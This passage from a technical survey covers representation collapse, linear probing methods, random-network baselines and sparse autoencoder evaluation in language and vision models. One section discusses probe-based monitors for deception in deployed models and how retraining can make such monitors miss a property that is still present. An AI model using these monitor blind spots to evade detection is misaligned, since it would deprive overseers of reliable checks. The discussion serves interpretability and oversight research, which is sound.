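Relative distance also matters for rounding. A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so its rounding error grows with its size. In bf16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring numbers are 0.0078 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.5 apart between 64 and 128.

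Von Strauss searched up to 100,000 texts for pairs whose representations become identical when rounded. He found none in bf16, and none after rounding further to 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs became identical in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. This rounding was crude, because the spacing between levels depended on the largest activation in the layer. If that activation is 300, the levels are 40 apart and every coordinate between −20 and 20 becomes zero. A few outliers could therefore have caused many of the collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded a model's weights to 4 bits, which changes the function the model computes but leaves its activations at a higher precision.

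Von Strauss also divided the distance between two prompts by the number of positions at which their tokens differ. This ratio fell as prompts got longer, which he takes as a sign that longer contexts bring difficult pairs closer together. However, two unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so the ratio would fall with length even if the distances stayed the same. The relative distances were fairly stable.

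### Long prompts with the same ending

Some prompts nevertheless have representations that come arbitrarily close to each other. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with a copy that has its last token repeated once. They proved that the two last-token representations converge as the sequence grows, if the effect of the position encodings fades to zero with distance. They call this representational collapse.

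A simple case shows the mechanism. Let a start token with vector $s$ precede $n$ copies of a token with vector $a$, and let the last token attend equally to all of them. The average is $(s+na)/(n+1)$, and one more copy of $a$ changes it by

$$\frac{a-s}{(n+1)(n+2)} .$$

At $n=50$ this is $(a-s)/2652$. If $a$ and $s$ differ by 1 in some coordinate, that coordinate changes by about 0.0004. The spacing of bf16 numbers just above 1 is much larger, so rounding would remove the change in most coordinates of that size. Both sequences must end in the same token because the skip connection would otherwise preserve the difference.

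This convergence comes from increasing the sequence length while the number of layers stays fixed, and it already occurs in a single layer. The rank collapse theorems instead fix the length and increase the depth. The result is also consistent with injectivity, because the distance can be positive for every pair of prompts and still tend to zero as the prompts get longer, as $1/n$ does when $n$ grows. Injectivity rules out a distance of exactly zero in exact arithmetic, but in a model that rounds its numbers, a small enough distance becomes zero.

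Barbero and colleagues observed this in Gemma 7B. They asked it to count the ones in a string and compared its final representations for two strings that differed by a single 1. At around 50 digits, the difference was close to the limit of machine precision. With random digits, the representations stayed apart for longer but still drew closer as the strings grew. In a copying task, placing a comma after every third digit kept the representations well separated. If rounding makes the representations of two strings identical, the model has to give the same count for both, and at least one count will be wrong.

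The condition on position encodings is restrictive, but *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) has a related theorem that covers RoPE. If a fixed opening is followed by more and more repetitions of one token, the last token's representation converges to that of the token on its own. In Llama 2, the paper reports this convergence in the output of the first attention layer within 500 repetitions. The opening's influence on the last token's vector fades, but the vectors at the opening's own positions do not change, so later tokens can still attend to them.

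A model can answer wrongly about a long string even when its representations have not merged. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long string of ones that ended in a zero. It began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. Its answers improved considerably when the prompt warned that the digit was not necessarily a 1, so the zero was still available to the model, at least under slightly different instructions.

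### Similar tokens in the same context

Single words can also become hard to tell apart. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) define contextual collapse as two different tokens having representations within a small distance $\delta$ of each other when they appear in the same contexts. They inserted pairs such as "their" and "there", "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", or two nearby years into template sentences, and measured the distances between their representations in a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model. The distances were close to zero in most layers and widened only in the last few, though pairs of numbers remained close even at the end.

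Measurements by Jaiswal and colleagues show that most of the distinctions survived the intermediate layers, although they argue that a distinction erased there is "permanently lost". If the two words had exactly the same representation at some layer, they would have the same one at every later layer, because the two sentences are identical up to that word and the causal mask hides everything after it. The distances between the representations widened again in later layers, so the representations could not have been exactly the same.

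The distances are not scaled by the length of the vectors, so it is also uncertain how close the words really came. The residual stream grows with depth, which by itself would make early distances look small and late ones large. Comparing each distance with that between two unrelated words at the same layer would help separate this growth from real changes in how close the words are.

Their theoretical argument does, however, identify a real limitation. Suppose a feedforward block has to produce outputs a distance $C$ apart for two words, and can stretch differences by at most a factor $\Lambda$. For at least one of the words, its error is then no smaller than

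$$\frac{C-\Lambda\delta}{2} .$$

With $C=1$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\Lambda=20$, the error is at least 0.4, however many units the block has. With $\Lambda=100$, the lower bound falls to zero. The information is present in both cases, but only the block with $\Lambda=100$ can stretch differences enough to use it.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made this dependence explicit in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They consider a property $Y$, a representation $X$ and a limited family $\mathcal V$ of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information is

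$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X),$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family achieves with access to $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest it achieves without. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct answer. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this becomes ordinary mutual information, the total amount that $X$ reveals about $Y$.

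Total information cannot increase from one layer to the next. This is the data processing inequality,

$$I(X_{l+1};Y)\le I(X_l;Y),$$

and it holds because layer $l+1$ receives nothing except the output of layer $l$. An injective layer keeps the total constant. Usable information has no such restriction. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let the property be their product $ab$. The table follows it through four successive layers.

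| Representation | Total information about $ab$ | Usable by a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| $(a,\,b)$ | 1 bit | 0 |
| $(a,\,b,\,ab)$ | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| $(a,\,b)$ | 1 bit | 0 |
| $(a)$ | 0 | 0 |

A linear classifier that reads $a$ and $b$ separately cannot achieve a lower loss than one that always gives each answer a probability of one half. The second layer adds no information, but it performs the multiplication that the classifier cannot do. The third layer makes the property unreadable again without destroying it. Only the fourth layer destroys it, and no later layer could recover it.

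In a transformer, the data processing inequality applies to the representations of all tokens together. A single token's vector can gain information as it passes through the layers, because attention brings in content from other positions. For example, the last token's embedding contains nothing about the words before it, but a few layers later its vector may uniquely identify the entire prompt.

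Several earlier findings fit a change in usable information better than an outright loss of information. The advantage of intermediate layers in the embedding tests by Skean and colleagues suggests that usable information rises and then falls with depth. Inside the tunnel, probes become less accurate on new classes, which means that linearly usable information falls, but this doesn't establish how much the total information changes.

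### Three grades of loss

For a given distinction between inputs, there are three possibilities at any layer:

- **Identical.** The representations are exactly equal in the number format that the model uses, at every position that later layers read. Nothing computed from them can separate the inputs.
- **Separable only by an unrestricted reader.** The representations differ, but a linear classifier cannot use the difference. Recovering it may take a nonlinear classifier, or a search that runs the model on one candidate after another.
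- **Linearly readable.** A linear classifier can make the distinction, including for inputs it did not see in training.

A single layer can make some distinctions easy to read and others hard. At the final layer of GPT-2, the model's next-token prediction is linearly readable, because the output layer is linear apart from the last normalisation. But telling 20-token prompts apart by their exact wording, from the last token's vector alone, probably requires a decoder with no restriction on the function it computes.

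The middle grade covers a wide range, from distinctions that a small nonlinear network finds easily to one that would take $10^{94}$ trials to find. The model's remaining layers are also limited in what they can extract, but they may be able to use a distinction that a linear classifier misses. A researcher can check whether two representations are exactly equal by comparing the stored numbers, and can show that a distinction is linearly readable by training a linear probe that succeeds. If the numbers differ and the probe fails, the researcher needs a more powerful probe to find out how accessible the distinction still is.

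## What probes of later layers can and cannot show

When a linear probe reads a property from a layer, or fails to, researchers tend to draw one of four conclusions:

1. The probe succeeds, so the layer contains the information.
2. The probe succeeds, so the network learned to represent the property.
3. The probe succeeds, so the network uses the property.
4. The probe fails, so the information is absent.

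Only the conclusion that the information is present is nearly safe. What can go wrong with the others depends on the kind of collapse.

| What happens in the network | Conclusion at risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs become exactly identical | None | Every probe fails, and rightly so |
| Inputs of one class merge (neural collapse, tunnel) | Absent | Differences within a class may survive at a very small scale |
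| A few massive activations dominate | Absent | They distort the scaling of the probe's inputs |
| Layers barely change the residual stream | Learned here, used here | Skip connections carry the property past layers that neither compute nor read it |
| An untrained network converges only partly | Learned | Random layers pass on much of what the input contains |
| Later layers collapse after failed training | Used | Early layers can keep readable features that no longer reach the output |

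### What a successful probe has found

A probe gives the same output for identical vectors, so if it succeeds on inputs outside its training set, the layer must still separate those inputs. Success on the training inputs shows much less, because a linear probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels.

The probe may also have detected a different property from the one the researcher intended. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that recognises the word "table" can label it a noun even if the representation contains no grammatical information. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how well probes can memorise tags for individual words. In its control task, each distinct word is given a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus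 its accuracy on the random ones.

On the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers above its word embeddings, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by just 0.1 points.

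Selectivity is less reliable for comparing layers. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 96.6 per cent, but selectivity rose to 31.4 because accuracy on the control task fell to 65.2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes of this layer rely less on word identity. But any layer that makes individual words harder to tell apart will lower the control score, so selectivity can rise with depth even if grammar is no easier for a probe to read from the layer.

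*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a reason for caution. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48 per cent on a control task with random tags. That result would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had ranked it the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone.

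The control also has to test for the shortcut the probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states will succeed in a patching experiment. States from early in the chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes beat it.

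Labels drawn at random for each example are a weaker control because they have no relation to new inputs. No probe can predict them better than chance, however much computation it does itself. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that a probe trained on random labels stayed at chance, and infers that its real probes read out existing information instead of computing the answer. If those labels were drawn separately for each example, the probe would have stayed at chance even if the real probes were computing the answer. Hewitt and Liang avoid this problem because words from their training set recur in the test set with the same random tags.

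### Measuring the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. Their online code sends the labels in growing blocks. After each block, sender and receiver train the same probe on everything sent so far, and use its predictions to compress the next block. With $K$ possible labels, $S$ blocks ending at examples $t_1,\dots,t_S$, and $p_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the length is

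$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

Poor predictions early on make the code longer, so a property the probe can learn from few examples gets a short code. A second version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights.

The table compares accuracy with the length of the online code for ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. Without the representations, the part-of-speech tags would take about 5,100 kilobits to encode.

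| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Code: real tags | Code: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but the code for those tags was much longer. Of ten probe designs at this layer, eight ranked the two tasks wrongly by accuracy, and none did by code length.

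Code length also separates trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random matrices, part-of-speech accuracy on the first layer fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. However, the online and variational codes sometimes give opposite results. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the trained second layer had a shorter online code than the random one (55 against 65 kilobits) but a longer variational code (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits).

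In minimum description length probing, a short code shows that a property is easy to extract from a layer, but it is not evidence that the network uses that property. The online code also relies on an ordinary probe, so a badly scaled layer can lengthen the code just as it can lower the probe's accuracy.

### Whether training put the information there

Probes on random networks test this directly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a significance test. With $T$ for the probe's accuracy on the trained network and $T_b$ for its accuracy on the $b$-th of $B$ random networks,

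$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

In the paper's first experiment, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT far better than chance. But no layer's results differed significantly from those for randomly reinitialised copies of BERT, although there was an upward trend in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random copies. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews or tend to be nouns. The layers that did not differ significantly may well contain information about sentiment or parts of speech, but this test does not show that training put it there.

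A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, found a similar result with a network that designs molecules. Linear probes decoded every chemical property essentially as well from an untrained network of the same architecture as from the trained one, with drug-likeness scores within 0.005 of each other. The researchers attribute the probes' success to the architecture and the description of the atoms in the input.

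The result is different when the network has to compute the property in several steps. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studies transformers that follow a chain of links through a permutation. Probes on an untrained model scored within 0.008 of chance, so the success of the same probes on trained models comes from training.

A random network can also be too weak a baseline. In another of the *Dead Salmons* experiments, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the representations of their names in a small Pythia model. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance. After the embeddings had passed through randomised transformer blocks, this fell to about 38 per cent at the last layer. A trained layer that passed the embeddings on unchanged would beat that baseline without having learned anything, so a layer's score also needs to be compared with that of the embeddings.

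### Whether the network uses it

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a linguistic property about equally well whether or not the network needed it for its task. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes can reach the same accuracy with different directions, and that the network may use one of them or none. To find out which direction the network uses, if any, a researcher has to change the representation and see whether the output changes.

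Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes in an image. The model takes tokens for image patches and one extra token, CLS, from which the answer is computed in such models. They took an image with two shapes, A and B, made a copy without B, and transplanted the token for A from the first image into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the predicted count from 1 to 2. Both images contain A, so a token that described only its own patch should not have changed the count.

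Probes found little information about the exact count in those middle-layer tokens. In the final layers, probes read the count from the shape tokens with over 90 per cent accuracy, but transplanting the tokens no longer affected the answer. At the last layer, transplanting them cannot affect the answer because no later block can move information from a shape token to the CLS token. Probes of the CLS token passed 90 per cent accuracy in the middle layers, well before transplanting it had any effect.

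Probes may perform weakly in the middle layers because the information there is imprecise. In an image with three shapes, restoring one token could raise the count from 1 to 2 but never to 3, so the tokens seem to move the count in the right direction without specifying it. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images on one trained model.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits language model activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and intervenes on the features that a probe weights most. Many of these features affected the probe's prediction but had little effect on the model's behaviour, while a smaller group affected both.

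An intervention that changes nothing is weaker evidence than one that changes the output. *Dead Salmons* gives an example in which two units, $A$ and $B$, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting $A$ to 0 never changes the output, because $B$ still has the copy. But setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, so the network uses both. Networks with skip connections can easily hold several copies of a feature, so a researcher should try adding the feature as well as removing it.

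### A perfect distinction that a probe misses

A probe can fail to separate two classes even when they don't overlap. Suppose the classes sit at $+0.01$ and $-0.01$ along one direction, with noise of standard deviation 0.001. The boundary is ten standard deviations from each class mean, so the classes are perfectly separable. All other directions have a standard deviation of 1 and carry no information about the class.

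Most probes produce a logit, a score that the logistic function turns into a probability. Logits of $\pm2$, which correspond to about 88 per cent confidence, need a weight of 200 on the informative direction. If the training loss includes 0.01 times the squared weight, this weight costs

$$0.01\times200^2=400 .$$

The benefit is far smaller, since the average prediction loss falls only from 0.69 to 0.13. The best weight under this penalty is about 0.25, which gives logits of $\pm0.0025$.

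Such tiny logits would still have the right sign if the layer contained nothing else. But in any finite sample, the irrelevant directions correlate slightly with the class by chance. With 1,000 training examples and 100 irrelevant directions, the probe's weights on those directions add random noise of around 0.6 to the logit of each new input. This noise is much larger than the signal, so accuracy is close to 50 per cent.

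Rescaling every direction to a standard deviation of 1 solves the problem. The classes then sit near $\pm1$, and logits of $\pm2$ need a weight of only 2, which adds a penalty of 0.04. Probing studies often rescale their data. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), for example, standardises each coordinate with the mean and standard deviation of the training set. Standardising coordinates is not enough if the small direction is a combination of large ones. If two coordinates both vary by about 1 and the class affects only their difference, standardising them separately leaves the difference as small as before. The researcher would have to rotate the data to its principal components first. Massive activations can add to the problem, because a few extreme tokens in the training set inflate the standard deviation of their coordinates, which shrinks those coordinates for the other tokens.

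Removing the penalty would also recover the distinction, but it creates another risk. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the weight that a regression probe puts on a principal component. With $c$ for the component's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ for its variance, $n$ examples and penalty $\lambda$, it is

$$w=\frac{c}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n}.$$

In the example above, with classes labelled $\pm1$, $c=0.01$ and $\sigma^2\approx0.0001$. Setting $\lambda/n=0.01$ reduces the weight from 99 to about 1, whereas a direction with variance 1 would lose only 1 per cent of its weight. Without the penalty, however, chance correlations also produce larger weights in directions with small variance. With 10,000 examples, an irrelevant direction of scale 0.01 typically gets a weight of about 1, a hundred times that of an irrelevant direction of scale 1.

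Emneby and colleagues tested the consequences in Llama-2-7B using probes for the birth years of well-known people. They transplanted each probe's direction from one person's representation to another's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. The unpenalised probe had the lowest decoding error, but its intervention error was 13.7, the same as without intervention. The best penalised probe reached 7.1, and a direction optimised for the intervention itself reached 6.4. They chose the penalty by intervention error, which somewhat favours the penalised probe.

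Part of the unpenalised probe's advantage in decoding must come from overfitting, since it had 4,096 weights for 8,000 examples and no separate test set. But sampling error cannot explain all of it, because the same pattern appeared in a small transformer for which the researchers could list every possible input of up to eight tokens. Some directions with tiny variance do contain a little information about the target that hardly affects the output.

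The right penalty therefore depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether a distinction survives should rescale the layer, try weak penalties, and test the probe on new inputs. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by intervention when the goal is to find a direction that the network uses.

Measuring rank can help interpret a failed probe. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) reports effective rank alongside every probe, and describes a feature as selectively dropped only if the rank is above 5. This distinguishes the loss of one feature from a general collapse. The rank check would not catch the example above, where the rank is high and the feature is still there.

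### Choosing a layer

As the embedding tests by Skean and colleagues showed, the last layer is often a poor choice. The best one often lay near the middle, and they proposed seven measures to explain why. Prompt entropy, dataset entropy and effective rank describe how widely the representations spread. InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME describe how well the representation of a text survives small changes such as swapped characters. The seventh, curvature, is the average angle between successive steps from token to token,

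$$\bar C=\frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{k=1}^{L-2}\arccos\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert},\qquad v_k=x_{k+1}-x_k,$$

for a text of $L$ tokens with vectors $x_1,\dots,x_L$.

In Pythia 410M, all the measures were strongly associated with task scores, most of all DiME, curvature and InfoNCE. This is limited support because the layers of one model form a sequence, so any two quantities that rise and fall smoothly with depth will be associated. The main statistic, distance correlation, also does not show whether high or low values are better. The earlier *Does Representation Matter* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of $-0.43$ between the entropy of intermediate layers and scores on the MMLU exam in Llama3-8B, but none in Mamba2-8B. Mamba2-8B scored only 26.8 per cent, and guessing gives 25, so there was little performance to predict.

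In a conference talk, Skean and colleagues turned the idea into a rule for choosing a layer in autoregressive models, which predict each token from the earlier ones. They recommended using the layer with the lowest entropy when no labelled data is available, and said this improves results by 5 to 10 per cent. A single very long vector causes most of the dip in entropy, so the rule may work mainly because the dip falls in the middle of the network.

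Skean and colleagues found a different pattern in vision models. Accuracy kept rising towards the last layers in four image transformers (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE). It peaked in the middle only in AIM, which predicts image patches one after another, as a language model predicts words.

Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* that earlier layers can still add useful information in such models. Their method, LOES, uses labelled examples to choose several layers with complementary representations. With DINOv2 on photographs of car models, a probe on the last layer scored 49.4 per cent, one on the last three layers together scored 50.1 per cent, and one on three layers chosen by LOES scored about 60 per cent.

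The best layers also depend on the task. In CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions, LOES chose layers 4 to 6 for cars and 8 to 10 for birds. In the speech model Wav2Vec 2.0, it chose the earliest layers for detecting fake speech and middle layers for recognising emotions. The middle layers gave 69.1 per cent accuracy on emotions, compared with 37.8 per cent for the last layer.

The measures proposed by Skean and colleagues did not reliably find these layers. Batra and colleagues chose four layers of ModernBERT, a 22-layer language model, in several ways and tested them on two text-classification datasets:

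| Four layers chosen by | Scenario of a request | Topic of a request |
|---|---|---|
| Position (the last four) | 63.4% | 79.2% |
| Curvature | 61.4% | 76.7% |
| Entropy | 74.6% | 91.9% |
| Chance | 77.5% | 93.9% |
| LOES | 78.5% | 94.5% |

Layers chosen by entropy did worse than randomly chosen ones on both datasets, and layers chosen by curvature did worse than the last four. Random choices vary, so the small gap between entropy-chosen and random layers may not be meaningful. On BERT-large, layers chosen by either measure did better on average than the last four. ModernBERT also learned by filling in masked words, but Skean's rule is for models that predict the next word.

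Similar measures are not reliable for comparing whole models. *IdEst* (2026) reports that three of them, including one based on effective rank, had only a limited correlation with probe accuracy across pretrained vision models. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) found that their usefulness depends on the architecture and the training objective. If labels are available, testing the layers directly is safer than relying on these measures.

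### When two probes move in opposite directions

In a trained classifier, compression within classes can make a probe for the training labels improve with depth while a probe for another property gets worse. Suppose each layer halves every difference within a class and leaves the class means unchanged. After seven layers, the scatter around each mean is 128 times smaller, so the classes are easier to separate. But a property that split each class into groups at $\pm1$ from its mean now splits it at $\pm0.008$, close to the distance at which the penalised probe failed. This could explain the tunnel effect, where probes for new classes lose accuracy in the same layers that separate the training classes.

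Probes can also get worse in later layers for properties that are related to the task. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a transformer trained on number puzzles with 81 cells. Probes for the digits still possible in a cell worked well in the middle layers but much worse at the last one, while probes for larger units such as rows and boxes stayed nearly perfect. Probes for different properties can also reach their best accuracy at different depths without declining afterward. In a 152-layer ResNet, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that a probe separating animals from objects stopped improving near layer 124, while one for 300 individual classes reached its maximum only at the end.

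This is a problem for monitoring, where a developer uses a probe on one layer of a deployed model to look for signs of, say, deception. A layer that is good for predicting the model's answer may be bad for detecting deception, so the developer has to choose the layer using examples of the property being monitored. If further training moves or shrinks the direction the probe reads, the probe's score could fall because its weights and scaling are out of date, even though the model still represents the property at that layer or an earlier one. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the property is absent.

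Monitors at several depths reduce this risk if the layers differ enough, since monitors on neighbouring layers often make the same errors. After each round of training, the developer should also test the monitor on known positive examples and refit it if it misses them. A monitor can detect a behaviour from a reliable by-product, even if the model doesn't use the direction that the monitor reads. But the by-product may be missing if the model later produces the behaviour in another way.

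## What sparse autoencoders find in trained and random networks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of candidate features without labels, whereas a linear probe can only detect a property that the researcher has labelled. Nobody knows the correct list for a real network, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Two kinds of random baseline can test these scores. Training an SAE on a random network shows whether a score depends on what the network learned. Fixing part of the SAE at random values while keeping the trained network shows whether the score depends on what the SAE learned.

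### Training and scoring an SAE

To train an SAE, a researcher runs the network on a large amount of text and collects one layer's representation $x$ of every token. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, used 500 million tokens and a dictionary of 73,728 directions for a layer with 2,304 dimensions. With $f$ for the SAE's activations and $\hat x$ for its reconstruction, training then minimises

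$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1\big].$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight on the sum of the activations. Each entry of $f$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Many newer SAEs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each token, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

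Four scores are common:

- **Explained variance** is $1-\mathbb E\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2/\mathbb E\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2$, where $\bar x$ is the mean representation.
- **Automatic explanation** uses one language model to describe a latent from texts that activate it, and another to predict from the description which other texts do.
- **Sparse probing** trains a linear probe for a labelled concept on only a few latents, often just one.
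- **Causal editing** copies some latents from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French.

### High explained variance with the details missing

Explained variance adds up squared errors, so a few very long vectors can decide it. Take the earlier text with one token of length 100 and 99 ordinary tokens of length 1, all at right angles. Suppose an SAE reproduces the long token exactly and outputs zero for every other token. Its squared error is 99, and the total squared distance of the tokens from their mean is about 9,998, so the explained variance is

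$$1-\frac{99}{9998}=0.990 .$$

This SAE gives all 99 ordinary tokens the same reconstruction. A much better one that halved the error on them would score 0.995.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in real models. Let $w_1$ be the share of the variance along the first principal component, the direction in which the representations vary most. If $U$ is the unexplained fraction of all variance, and $U_1$ and $U_{\text{rest}}$ are the unexplained fractions along that direction and outside it, then

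$$U=w_1U_1+(1-w_1)\,U_{\text{rest}} .$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $U_1$ is close to zero and $U_{\text{rest}}\approx U/(1-w_1)$. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, where $w_1$ was about 0.999, the SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33.0 per cent of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

Leaving out the first token of each text does not always solve the problem. It reduced $w_1$ from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but $w_1$ was still 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Preprocessing also affects the measurements. For one published GPT-2 dictionary, $U_{\text{rest}}$ was 10.9 times $U$ on the raw activations but 1.03 times $U$ after the SAE's input normalisation.

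Massive activations can also make the score too low. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) used SAEs that reconstructed these activations badly. In layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the error, so the total error was a poor measure of how well the SAEs reconstructed ordinary tokens.

### Many ways to rebuild one direction

A dominant direction can also distort which latents look important. Suppose a token's representation is $(10,0)$. One latent with direction $(1,0)$ can reproduce it with an activation of 10. Two latents with directions $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0.6,-0.8)$ can also reproduce it with activations of 8.33 each, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK does not favour either solution if both stay within its limit. A penalty on the sum of activations favours the single latent, because its sum is 10 rather than 16.7.

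Researchers often measure a latent's importance by setting it to zero and seeing how much the model's loss rises. Switching off the first of the two latents leaves $(5,-6.7)$, which contains a large component that the original representation didn't have. The latent then looks important mainly because it was cancelling the other.

Delisle and Tan found this pattern in GPT-2. Of the 50 latents whose removal raised the loss most, about 47 had no close match in an SAE trained from different starting weights. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. Adding a penalty on activation size raised the share with a match from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. They also tried removing the first principal component before training the SAE and adding it back to the output, after which 73 to 99.5 per cent of the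 top 50 latents in the affected models had a match.

SAEs may also use many latents to encode the length of a token's vector. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) classified 13.4 per cent of the 64,450 active latents in a standard SAE as encoding direction, and the rest as encoding mostly length. Normalisation removes that length from the next block's input.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of the models:

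| Version | Weights and embeddings |
|---|---|
| Trained | The finished model |
| Initial | Pythia's own weights from before training |
| Fully randomised | Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Randomised except embeddings | The same, but with the trained embeddings and output layer |
| Noise control | The trained model, with a new random embedding for every occurrence of a token |

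A latent therefore cannot learn to recognise a word in the noise control, but it can in the other random versions, which give every word a fixed embedding.

For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write and test explanations of them. In the main test, they marked tokens in a text and asked the model whether the marks fitted the explanation. They scored the results by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 if the model ranks every correct example above every incorrect one. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Randomised versions of the smaller models had relatively low scores. Explained variance was broadly similar for trained and randomised networks, and often far lower for the control.

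The measure that did differ was the variety of tokens that activate a latent. If $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token type $v$ in its strongest examples, the token entropy is

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v .$$

A latent that responds to only one token type has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, so the latents of later layers were less tied to single words. In the randomised models, entropy was generally lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth.

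The noise control had high entropy at every layer, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. It is more informative when the explanations are also accurate. The experiment shows only that a high average explanation score is not enough to prove that SAEs have found learned features in a trained model, not that they fail to find them.

### Why random networks have readable latents

Some of the structure that an SAE finds is already in the text. Suppose a token's representation is a sparse sum of features, $x=Dz+\varepsilon$, where $z$ has few nonzero entries and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

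$$Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon .$$

The feature directions change, but the same features are active. A latent that responds to the word "tank" in a random network can therefore have a correct explanation, even though the network has learned nothing about tanks. Skip connections strengthen this effect by carrying the embeddings forward. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that even in trained models, residual-stream vectors at every layer closely resembled the vectors produced by processing single tokens alone.

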